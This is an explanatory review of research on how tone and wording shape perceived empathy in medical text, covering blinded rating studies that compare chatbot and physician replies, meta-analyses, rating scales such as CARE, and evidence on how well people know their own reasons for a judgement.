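# How tone and wording shape perceived empathy in medical text, and what this means for evaluating AI-written medical communication

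## What perceived empathy in medical text is and how it is measured

Perceived empathy is how caring and understanding a reader judges a text to be, whatever its author felt. In medicine, the text is usually a reply to a patient's message, an explanation of a test result or a summary of a visit. Much of the recent research dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text). Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, cited estimates that electronic messages from patients had risen 1.6-fold with the pandemic and that each one added 2.3 minutes of work for clinicians. A program that could draft the replies looked useful, provided that patients found its writing acceptable.

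In most comparisons since then, people who read a chatbot's reply beside a clinician's, without knowing which was which, have also tended to judge the chatbot's more empathetic. How much this matters depends on what the readers are responding to. If wording alone can produce a high empathy score, the score is weak evidence that the medical advice is right.

### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

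Psychologists do not agree on what empathy is. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a University of Cambridge paper, draws on a review of 43 definitions. Many distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Compassion adds a motive to help. Social psychologists mostly study the inner response, while medical researchers look at what the caregiver does. In 2002, Mercer and Reynolds defined clinical empathy as understanding the patient's perspective, communicating that understanding, and acting on it.

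For written text, it is more useful to distinguish between felt, expressed and perceived empathy. Felt empathy is what the author feels. Expressed empathy is what appears in the text, such as an apology or a sentence that restates the patient's worry. Perceived empathy is how empathetic the reader judges the text to be. Researchers can analyse expressed empathy without asking readers for their opinions. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) set out to compare emotional content in this way, starting from 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth site.

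A doctor's feelings and the wording of a message can easily differ. A tired doctor can paste in a sympathetic template, and a worried one can type two curt lines. Readers can also judge the same words differently. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, a November 2026 article, describes nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants, who found identical AI-written replies more empathic when the researchers attributed them to a human. A text's source label is what readers are told about who wrote it, whether or not that is true.

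Researchers studying medical text almost always measure empathy by asking readers to rate it, though a few count sympathetic phrases. The ratings describe how a text struck its readers. They can't settle whether a language model has a state of mind, and nobody interviews physicians about their own state of mind when they wrote their replies. The common claim that "chatbots are more empathetic than doctors" is therefore a poor summary of this literature.

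### How a rating study works

In a typical study, researchers take real patient questions from a public forum or a hospital's message system. They collect a clinician's reply to each question and ask a chatbot the same question. They then delete phrases that would reveal who wrote each reply, shuffle the order and ask people to rate both replies. This is called blinded rating because the raters do not know who wrote each reply.

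Blinding hides a reply's source but not its style, and a chatbot's style can be easy to spot. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, 30 participants scored replies for compassion and then guessed which ones a machine had written. The replies that looked most machine-made still scored well against the human ones.

The rater is also rarely the patient who asked the question. Anyone else who rates the reply is a proxy rater, such as a doctor, a medical student, a member of the public, or someone with the same illness as the patient.

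In one exchange that raters scored for Ayers and colleagues, a person had splashed bleach into an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician's three-sentence reply said it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye after any contact with a chemical, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began by saying it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, named the symptoms that call for urgent care, and added that blindness was unlikely. On average, the raters gave ChatGPT's reply 4.67 out of 5 for empathy and the physician's 2.33.

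The rinsing time, the warning symptoms and the telephone number are clinical content, meaning the medical facts, advice, warnings and next steps in a text. The apology is a stylistic cue, a feature of wording or layout that can change while the clinical content stays the same. So are names, validating phrases and softer verbs. Such cues often add warmth, the degree to which wording signals friendliness and good intent. Warmth is separate from how confident the text sounds. The two replies about the bleach differ in both content and style (the chatbot left out Poison Control, and the physician left out the 15-minute rinsing time), so we can't tell from the scores which difference the raters rewarded.

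The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others, also complicates measurement. A reader who finds a reply kind may rate its information higher as well, and a thorough answer can seem caring.

### The forum study that set the pattern

Ayers and colleagues published their comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023. The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators check the credentials of those who answer as health professionals. The team randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with one member's question and one verified physician's reply. On 22 and 23 December, they entered the full text of each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

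The raters were licensed professionals in fields such as paediatrics, oncology and infectious disease. Three of them read each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They first picked the better reply, then scored "the quality of information provided", from very poor to very good, and "the empathy or bedside manner provided", from not empathetic to very empathetic. The team converted these ratings to a scale of 1 to 5 and averaged them across the three raters, reasoning that such judgements have no correct answer.

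The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies had a mean empathy score of 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the physicians' replies. The average score was 4 ("empathetic") or higher for 45.1% of the chatbot's replies and 4.6% of the physicians'.

Later accounts often repeat those two percentages, which differ nearly tenfold, but the size of the ratio depends partly on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), 85.1% of the chatbot's replies qualify, compared with 19.5% of the physicians', a ratio of a little over four. The physicians were also volunteers answering strangers whose records they could not see, and their replies averaged 52 words, while the chatbot's averaged 211. The chatbot's lead was smaller against the longest physician replies, but it remained.

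The chatbot's replies averaged 4.13 for quality and the physicians' averaged 3.26. The raters put 27.2% of the physicians' replies below "acceptable", compared with 2.6% of the chatbot's. These scores do not measure accuracy on its own, because the raters scored overall quality and each decided how much weight to give accuracy. No one checked the replies separately for errors or invented facts, and the raters had no reference answer or list of warnings that a safe reply should contain.

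The paper's sample exchanges also show that the same reply does not always rank higher on preference, quality and empathy. When a person who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor, the physician replied with a bare list of danger signs and told them to go to the emergency room if any appeared. Raters scored this reply higher for quality than the chatbot's, 4.67 to 4.33, but they all preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored higher for empathy, 4.67 to 2.33. In an exchange about a lingering cough, the chatbot's reply scored slightly higher on both scales, but two-thirds of the raters preferred the physician's.

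Quality and empathy scores had a correlation of 0.59 across all the physicians' replies, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the chatbot's replies, the correlation was 0.32. A halo effect would produce correlations like these. But physicians who take trouble over a reply also tend to make it both fuller and kinder, which would produce them too. The chatbot's correlation may be lower only because its quality scores bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to correlate. The study's design makes it impossible to distinguish between these explanations.

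Ayers and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Nobody had validated or piloted the two rating questions, and the raters were coauthors who may have mistaken length for empathy. No patients rated the answers. The use of coauthors is less worrying because a large sample of online participants gave the same verdict in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a later replication. But those participants were bystanders too, and as the news site Quartz pointed out in July 2026, the people scoring such answers have no stake in them.

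### What the pooled studies show

Other teams soon repeated the design with other specialties and models. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found 15 studies that compared a chatbot with human health workers on empathy, using questions from real patients. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health workers in 13 of them. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the clinicians.

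The reviewers could pool data from 13 of the 15 studies, including one of the dermatology studies. The average standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). A standardised mean difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare results from different scales, such as a 5-point scale and a 50-point scale.

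If AI replies score 0.87 standard deviations higher on average than human replies, a randomly chosen AI reply will score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time. This assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation, σ. The AI score minus the human score then has a mean of 0.87σ and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, since the variances of two independent draws add up. The chance that this difference is above zero is Φ(0.87/√2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73, where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Howcroft and colleagues report the same 73%. The figure is a rough guide, because real ratings on a 5-point scale cluster at a few values and often tie.

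Results also varied very widely around this average. The reviewers reported an I² of 97%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results was beyond what sampling chance would produce. Individual studies ranged from −0.99, a clear win for dermatologists, to 2.08, in a study of replies to patients' complaints. The best-known result in the field, from the forum study by Ayers and colleagues, is far from typical. At 1.91, it was the second-highest of the 13, which by the same calculation as before means a 91% chance of the chatbot winning.

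The nine studies of GPT-4 averaged 1.03. The four studies of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, averaged 0.51, with an interval that included zero. The reviewers report a variance of 0.19 between the GPT-4 studies, which suggests that the result of another similar study would fall between about −0.1 and 2.1. A hospital that ran its own comparison could therefore find no advantage or a very large one.

Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six. All the raters were observers, and clinicians wrote to their own patients with the records to hand in only two of the 15 studies. Most of the human answers were one-off replies from strangers, which may be a low bar for comparison. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, an August 2026 study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, 30 health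 professionals gave AI-only and physician-only explanations empathy scores that did not differ significantly.

### One question or ten

In 14 of the 15 studies, the researchers measured empathy with an unvalidated tool, meaning that nobody had tested whether it gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to measure. Eleven used a single-item rating, which measures empathy with one question, usually answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions differed despite their shared label. One team asked about the "compassion" of the reply, and another gave only the word "Empathy" and a scale from 1 to 10. In a study of a hospital reception desk, the lowest score stood for a "detached tone".

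Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, had 64 German patients compare GPT-4's answers with those of an online panel of physicians. They asked the patients, "How empathetic or friendly would you rate the response to the question?" Because of the "or", a patient who found a reply friendly but thought it missed the point could correctly give it five stars. Friendliness conveys warmth, but clinical empathy, as Mercer and Reynolds defined it, also requires understanding and action, so the item lets tone count as empathy. The team asked about correctness and possible harm in separate questions, but put those only to physicians.

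Single-item ratings are quick to collect, even for hundreds of replies, and they record a first impression without imposing a theory of empathy on the reader. But they provide no way to check whether raters mean the same thing by "empathy".

The main alternative is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, a ten-item patient questionnaire that researchers at the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh developed and validated for general practice. EMERGE's *Consultation And Relational Empathy (CARE)*, an entry in an online catalogue of survey measures, gives the full wording. Every item completes the question "How was the doctor at...", and the patient answers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. The first item is "Making you feel at ease", which a note explains as being friendly and warm. Later items include "Really listening", "Explaining things clearly"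 and "Making a plan of action with you".

One of the ten items explicitly covers friendliness, so a kind tone alone should not be enough for a high total. But the scale does not separate style from clinical content, and it was not designed to. For example, the item on clear explanations also covers whether the doctor gave adequate information, which a patient may be unable to judge.

The scale also fits text badly. According to the official CARE Measure website, it measures empathy during a one-on-one consultation, and patients fill it in after the visit. The note on listening mentions a doctor who looks at the computer while the patient talks. A rater who has only a paragraph from an unknown author must guess at such behavior or interpret it metaphorically, so the scale's validation in consultations does not automatically carry over to text.

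Of the 15 studies, only *ChatGPT vs. neurologists* (Maida, Moccia and colleagues, 2024) used CARE, with one change to its wording. In the study, 1,133 people in Italy with multiple sclerosis read two answers to each of four common questions without knowing who wrote them. One answer came from GPT-3.5, and the other was one that five neurologists had agreed on in online meetings. A separate group of neurologists had checked the chatbot's answers and found no mistakes. After statistical adjustment, ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on the 10-to-50 scale. This is a small difference, equivalent to a standardised mean difference of 0.15, or about a 54% chance that ChatGPT's answer would score higher.

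Even that small lead comes from one question, about what to do about feeling more tired in summer, on which ChatGPT averaged 34.2 and the neurologists 28.9. Without that question, the unadjusted average difference is roughly zero. The chatbot was ahead by less than a point on a new brain lesion and on tiredness after long walks, and the neurologists led by 1.3 on whether an antibiotic was safe to take. Preference again did not always match the CARE scores, as 61% chose the neurologists' answer about tiredness after walking although the chatbot's scored slightly higher.

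The evidence is too thin to conclude that a better scale makes the chatbot's advantage disappear. The neurologists wrote their answers together for the study, unlike a volunteer writing 52 words on Reddit, and the raters had the disease in question. A study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, found a difference nearly as small, 0.23, on an unvalidated scale from 0 to 10. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the scale directly by having the same raters score the same replies with both a single item and CARE.

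### The 2026 meta-analysis and the age of the models

In a newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in July, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled four of them. The standardised mean difference was 1.02, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60. At least three of the four studies, those on the German platform, on multiple sclerosis and on autism, are also in the pool of Howcroft and colleagues, so the new estimate provides less confirmation than an independent one would.

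The paper identifies the fourth study in one passage as a study of inflammatory bowel disease that found almost no difference, and in another as the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. With equal weights and the effect sizes from the 2025 review, the pooled average is about 0.6 if the bowel-disease study is included and about 1.1 if the forum study is. The reported 1.02 is closer to the second figure, though Richter and colleagues may have calculated the individual effects differently. In a commentary that November, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) wrote that trust and safety, the outcomes that matter most for wider use, are still unknown.

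Nearly all of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A few studies also tested early versions of Claude, Gemini, the French chatbot Le Chat, China's ERNIE Bot or Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Neither pooled estimate includes GPT-5 or any later model.

Results for newer models are only beginning to appear, and they are hard to compare with the older scores because they come from different questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors judged replies to health questions from Reddit in ten domains, including empathy. Agreement that the replies met the standard was above 90% in nine domains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in seven for GPT-5. Empathy was one of the three domains where GPT-5 did not reach that level. For replies from physicians on Reddit, disagreement was at least 45% in nine domains.

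## The view that readers judge empathy by tone and phrasing

Some researchers think readers judge how caring a medical text is mainly by its tone and phrasing, and much less by its clinical content. If they are right, a developer could raise a text's empathy score just by changing a few words. The forum study by Ayers and colleagues can't settle this, because its replies differed in length and advice as well as tone.

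A survey from Monash University is better evidence for this view because the two texts it compared are equally long and describe the same appointment. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) recruited 275 adults in Australia through social media and Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. As part of a longer questionnaire about AI in healthcare, participants compared a summary written by GPT-4 with one written by a general practitioner (GP).

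### One consultation, two summaries

A clinical expert wrote a conversation between a doctor and a woman named Camila, who cares for her grandmother, Phoebe Smith. The doctor explains that Phoebe has severe, progressive dementia and is increasingly frail. She was recently in hospital with a urine infection that made her very confused, and antibiotics cleared it up.

Zhou and colleagues gave the conversation to a practising GP and asked for a routine summary that the patient could keep. They also prompted GPT-4 to act as a GP and write a summary of the conversation for the patient to refer back to at home. Participants read a short excerpt of the conversation and the matching summaries, labelled A (GPT-4's) and B (the GP's), without being told who wrote them.

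Each summary is 51 words. GPT-4's summary introduces Camila as "the primary carer and medical decision-maker for her grandmother" and adds, "Phoebe has severe, progressive dementia and increasing frailty." It ends by saying the infection was "successfully treated with antibiotics". The GP's summary opens with "Phoebe Smith's 23-year-old granddaughter Camilla" and mentions that they met by video. It calls the grandmother "Mrs Smith" and describes her as "a 85 year old who suffers from progressive dementia". It mentions the antibiotics but not whether they worked.

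Both texts are less warm than most chatbot replies. They refer to Camila in the third person, although she would take the summary home, and neither contains a kind word about how hard it is to look after someone with dementia. If readers still see a difference in empathy between the two, small stylistic cues may be enough to create it.

Participants had to answer each of four questions by choosing one summary. The table's last column gives a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's share of the votes.

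| Question | GPT-4's summary | GP's summary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better captures the key issues? | 195 (70.9%) | 80 (29.1%) | 66% to 76% |
| Which feels more empathetic or patient-centred? | 170 (61.8%) | 105 (38.2%) | 56% to 68% |
| Which would you prefer to receive? | 195 (70.9%) | 80 (29.1%) | 66% to 76% |
| Which did AI generate? | 148 (53.8%) | 127 (46.2%) | 48% to 60% |

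The intervals come from the usual formula for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For empathy, this is 0.618 ± 1.96 × √(0.618 × 0.382/275), or 0.618 ± 0.057. The lower end is above 0.5, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance in who took the survey. The interval for the last question includes 0.5. If all 275 participants had answered by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 148 to 127 would occur a little more than one time in five. The participants may have been guessing, or may have had a slight ability to spot the AI text.

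Participants also explained their choices in their own words. On empathy, one wrote that the tone of GPT-4's summary was "a bit warmer, less clinical". Another liked that it "actually uses people's names". A third noticed that the GP had written "suffers from" where GPT-4 had written "has" (guides to respectful language about dementia often discourage "suffers from"). Zhou and colleagues concluded that people had judged empathy mainly by wording and style, not by the medical information.

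Participants gave similar reasons when they guessed which summary was the machine's. They mentioned text that "feels more emotionless" or seems to follow a template, but rarely mentioned a clinical error. Their beliefs about authorship seem to have mattered little to their preferences. GPT-4's summary was still more popular among people who thought the GP's was the AI text, so a general liking for AI or prejudice against it explains the result poorly.

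### Other differences between the summaries

The clinical content of the two summaries differs considerably for such short texts, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as broadly similar. The GP left out the severity of the dementia, Phoebe's growing frailty, the success of the treatment and Camila's role as medical decision-maker, all of which appear in the conversation and in GPT-4's summary. GPT-4 gave Phoebe's date of birth, which Camila states in the conversation, while the GP gave Phoebe's age. The GP added Camila's age and the video call, neither of which appears in the published excerpt of the conversation. The GP also misspelled Camila's name and made two grammatical errors.

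Several of these differences could affect perceived empathy regardless of tone. A carer may feel that the doctor has understood her position if the summary records that she makes her grandmother's medical decisions. Reading that a treatment worked is reassuring. A doctor who gets your name wrong can seem inattentive. The question also gave readers a reason to consider content, since it asked which summary felt more "empathetic or patient-centred". Someone could reasonably call a summary patient-centred because it covers what a carer needs to know. The "empathetic or friendly" question that Armbruster and colleagues asked had the same problem.

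The votes also suggest that the summaries differed in more than tone. The gap between them was 24 percentage points on empathy and 42 points on both capturing the key issues and overall preference. If tone were the main difference, the gap should have been widest on empathy. At least 25 people chose GPT-4's summary for the key issues and the GP's for empathy, because 195 chose GPT-4's for the key issues and only 170 chose it for empathy.

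Zhou and colleagues nevertheless call the size of the empathy difference one of their most striking findings and write that opinions diverged more strongly on empathy than on some other measures. Only the authorship question had a smaller gap. Tone may still have decided many of the empathy votes, but the survey asked about the key issues first, and a good opinion of GPT-4's coverage could have influenced the empathy votes through a halo effect.

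A further weakness is that the survey used only one pair of texts. The confidence intervals reflect variation among respondents but not among the texts they could have read. Another GP might have written something kinder, and GPT-4 might have produced something colder on a second run. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4 and GPs differ in general or only these two texts do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that more scenarios would have made the survey too long.

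They also showed everyone GPT-4's summary first, so that all participants would judge the same material in the same context. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the text from any effect of its position. Reversing the order for half the participants would have solved the problem without lengthening the survey.

Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that perceived empathy is highly sensitive to style and framing. One examined physicians' and chatbots' replies to patients' questions about cancer. In the other, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants across four experiments rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than replies written by people, including trained crisis-line volunteers.

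However, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared whole replies and never changed the wording while keeping the content the same, so their results can't show which features led to the higher ratings. The replies also responded to accounts of happy and painful personal experiences, and contained no clinical content that readers could have weighed against the tone.

In two of the experiments, the researchers varied whether readers knew who had written each reply. GPT-4's lead over the crisis-line volunteers was 0.83 points on a 5-point scale when they hid the source, and 0.38 points when they labelled the replies truthfully. The replies came from the same set, so the source label alone removed more than half of the lead. This supports what Zhou and colleagues say about framing, if "framing" includes telling readers who wrote a text, but it counts against the idea that wording alone determines perceived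 empathy.

The last experiment comes closer to explaining why GPT-4 did well. Its 58 participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was, and GPT-4 scored higher on all three. These ratings statistically accounted for part of its lead in compassion. Since the same people gave both sets of ratings, a good overall impression could have raised them all.

### Whether people know why they judged as they did

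The case for tone therefore depends heavily on the reasons participants gave, and at least one of those reasons fits the texts badly. One participant praised GPT-4's summary because it "actually uses people's names", but both texts use names three times. GPT-4 wrote "Camila", "Phoebe Smith" and "Phoebe", and the GP wrote "Phoebe Smith", "Camilla" and "Mrs Smith". The participant may have been responding to the use of a first name instead of a title, or to the correct spelling of "Camila", so the comment, though probably sincere, does not identify what made the difference.

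Psychologists have argued for decades about how people explain their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people usually can't observe the mental process that produced a judgement. Instead, they report what would plausibly cause such a judgement, although they feel as if they are observing their own thinking.

One of their experiments is especially relevant because it used a text. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it increased the scene's emotional impact. But the description made no detectable difference to the impact students reported, which differed between the two groups by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale.

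People can also fail to notice something that influences their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. If the fixed order of the two summaries influenced the Australian participants, they would probably not have said so either. The direction of any such effect is hard to predict, because the stockings on the far right were last in the row, whereas GPT-4's summary came first.

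In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said that the traits had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them find the traits irritating. Someone who preferred GPT-4's summary because it covered more of the conversation could make the same mistake. They might hear its tone as warm because they already liked the text, and then give the tone as their reason for preferring it.

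In the experiment closest to a judgement of empathy, participants read a file about a woman applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre, then judged how sympathetic she would be towards clients. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether she had been in a serious car accident. The influence participants attributed to each detail correlated at only 0.14 with its actual effect on their judgements of sympathy, compared with 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence.

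Another group, who had read only a brief description of each detail, predicted how it would affect such judgements. Their predictions correlated at 0.84 with the first group's explanations of their sympathy ratings. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were drawing on the same common beliefs about what makes someone seem sympathetic. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the exact figures are unreliable. Critics soon objected to the statistical tests too, and argued that a reanalysis of this experiment showed people had some access to their reasons.

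A more recent set of experiments also suggests that people have more insight into their own choices than they are often credited with. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

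The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The results for homes surprised many specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outside observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers were less accurate on average than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people knew something about their own reasons beyond what common beliefs or their visible choices could provide.

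But the task made self-knowledge fairly easy. The attributes were named and listed in a table, and participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. A reader comparing two summaries makes one choice, has no list of features and may never have thought about what makes a tone warm. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

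The two groups of researchers disagree about how well people know what influences their judgments, but both checked what people said by changing the possible influence. Morris and colleagues could tell whether kitchen quality mattered to someone because they varied it from one choice to the next. In the Australian survey, everyone saw the same two texts, so readers' explanations can't be checked in this way.

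Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. The comment about "suffers from" meets part of this standard, because the phrase appears in only one of the summaries and a reader could plausibly find it harsh. But the summaries also differ in content, spelling and layout of facts, so there are many other plausible causes. Almost anyone asked what makes a text empathetic would also say a warm tone.

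Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many participants mentioned tone. They used a program to sort the answers to each open question into nine clusters of similar comments, then interpreted each cluster themselves. This is a reasonable way to find themes in a large set of comments, but it can't show that style was the main reason, because the paper reports neither the size of the clusters nor how often people gave reasons related to content.

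The comments are more useful as suggestions for experiments. To test the one about "suffers from", researchers could replace the phrase with "has" in the GP's summary, change nothing else and show each version to half of a new group. If the ratings stayed the same, the verb would not explain the gap, however many people mentioned it. Researchers can also measure the features of replies directly. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* did this by coding key verbal elements in chatbots' and physicians' answers. A simpler check would be to ask people who have not seen either summary what makes a medical text empathetic. If they also mentioned a warm tone and people's names, the original comments might reflect only common beliefs about empathy.

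The survey shows that most of these readers found one AI-written summary more empathetic than one GP's summary, that they could not reliably identify the AI's work, and that some saw tone and single words as signs of empathy. It does not show how much those signs influenced their votes, or whether the result would hold for other texts. The sample may also differ from the patients and carers who most need such summaries, since 71% had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% rated their technology skills as intermediate or advanced.

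Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluations of medical AI cover tone and respectfulness as well as accuracy. They also warn developers against using empathy cues to "hide deficiencies in accuracy and privacy". In their survey, 75.6% of participants agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information. But the survey did not test whether kind wording can hide such faults. GPT-4's summary was the more complete of the two and got Camila's name right, so readers who preferred it were not overlooking an error because of its tone.

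## The view that good wording is part of good care

On this view, style is part of what a medical text should get right, so tone may be worth scoring even if it is no guide to whether the advice is correct. An evaluation that treats style as noise misses part of what patients need. Howick, Mittoo and colleagues (2020), in *A price tag on clinical empathy?*, call good communication a pillar of medical professionalism, which clinicians owe to patients whatever it costs. If they are right, considerate wording would deserve credit even if it had no effect on health. Supporters of this view also think that it does have effects, and researchers have tested some of them.

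### Effects on health and memory

Most of the evidence comes from spoken consultations. Howick, Moscrop and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations*, pooled randomised trials that compared patients' outcomes after ordinary consultations with those after more empathic or positive ones. In seven trials, empathic consultations improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by a standardised mean difference of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). By the same calculation as for the chatbot ratings, a patient from the empathic group would do better than one from the comparison group about 55% of the time.

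Positive messages about treatment had a larger effect. They improved psychological outcomes, mostly pain, by 0.43 in 18 trials, and physical outcomes by 0.18 in 11 trials. However, telling a patient that a treatment is likely to help is a matter of clinical content as much as style, so a writer can't add it just to make a message more pleasant.

The effect of empathy is also hard to attribute to wording. In *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, Smith, Bishop and colleagues (2020) examined what practitioners in the seven empathy trials had learned to do. They learned to explain the treatment in five trials, to be friendly in four, and to use body language such as nodding and leaning forward in four. The largest effect, 0.52, came from a trial of sham acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome, but the comparison group's first consultation lasted less than five minutes, so those patients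 missed out on time as well as kind words. In a trial on back pain, patients who had the empathic consultation did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues could not work out which behaviours helped.

In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, chatbots led in empathy ratings by 0.87. That number measures how empathetic observers found the text, so it can't be converted into an effect on how patients fared, which is what the 0.18 measures. A large lead in ratings is compatible with a small health benefit or none.

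Larger reviews are more positive but less precise. *Genetics, Epigenetics, and the Environment* summarises a review by Nembhard and associates, which covered 470 studies of empathy in healthcare. Among the studies that measured outcomes, 81% found significantly better clinical outcomes with greater empathy, and 17 of 18 randomised studies found significant benefits. Counting significant results doesn't show how large the benefits are, and journals publish positive findings more readily. In 62% of the studies, clinicians reported their own empathy, which is weak evidence of how their words came across. *The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients. Every trial pointed towards higher satisfaction, but the reporting was too poor for the reviewers to estimate an overall effect.

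Empathy might also help patients remember what a doctor tells them, which is the purpose of written summaries. For *The power of clinician-expressed empathy to increase information recall*, Westendorp, Stouthard and colleagues (2021) recorded 41 consultations between oncologists and women with incurable breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals. They scored each oncologist's empathy from 0 to 100, taking into account tone of voice, interruptions and responses to emotion, then compared each recording with what the patient wrote down afterwards.

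Patients remembered 61% of the information on average, and they remembered more when the consultation was more empathic (p = 0.041). The association was clearest for the aims and benefits of treatment (p = 0.028). It was not significant for treatment options or side effects, which patients remembered worst, at 40%. The study was observational and included 41 people, which is too little evidence for Westendorp and colleagues' claim that empathy is a powerful tool for improving recall. Both significant results would lose significance after a standard correction for testing four outcomes, and more empathic oncologists may also explain things better. Changes in anxiety did not explain the link, although the researchers had expected empathy to help by calming patients.

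Experiments with filmed consultations avoid some of these problems because the researchers control what the clinician says. According to Westendorp and colleagues, several have found that empathic wording improves recall. Others have found no effect on how people feel. In *Can nocebo information and empathy alleviate symptoms in advanced cancer?*, 160 women, some with current or past cancer, each watched one of four videos. In some, a clinician gave reassurance of continuing support, but this made no detectable difference to the viewers' anxiety.

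### When a change of wording changes the message

A second reason to score style is that it can be hard to separate from meaning. One participant in the Australian survey disliked the phrase "suffers from dementia". Unlike "has dementia", it implies that the person is suffering, which is true of only some people with dementia. Person-first wording, such as "a person with diabetes" instead of "a diabetic", avoids defining someone by an illness. Writing that a patient "refused" a test makes the patient sound more difficult than writing that they "declined" it.

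The wording of medical notes can affect treatment. In a 2018 experiment, Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same fictional patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. The notes gave equivalent medical information, but one used neutral language and the other cast doubt on his pain and portrayed him negatively. Readers of the negative note had a lower opinion of the patient (20.6 compared with 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35), and the junior doctors among them chose less aggressive pain treatment.

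This is good evidence that wording matters, because the researchers varied it while keeping the medical facts the same. It concerns harm from hostile language, though. Even if removing a phrase that makes a doctor doubt someone's pain works, adding a phrase meant to make a reader feel cared for may not. The readers were also clinicians and trainees, whereas most studies of chatbot empathy concern text for patients.

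Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made a related argument about AI-written summaries of medical records in *JAMA* in January 2024. They pointed out that such summaries had no comprehensive standards beyond a general expectation that they be accurate and concise. Yet two accurate summaries can differ a good deal. They wrote that "[v]ariations in summary length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024).

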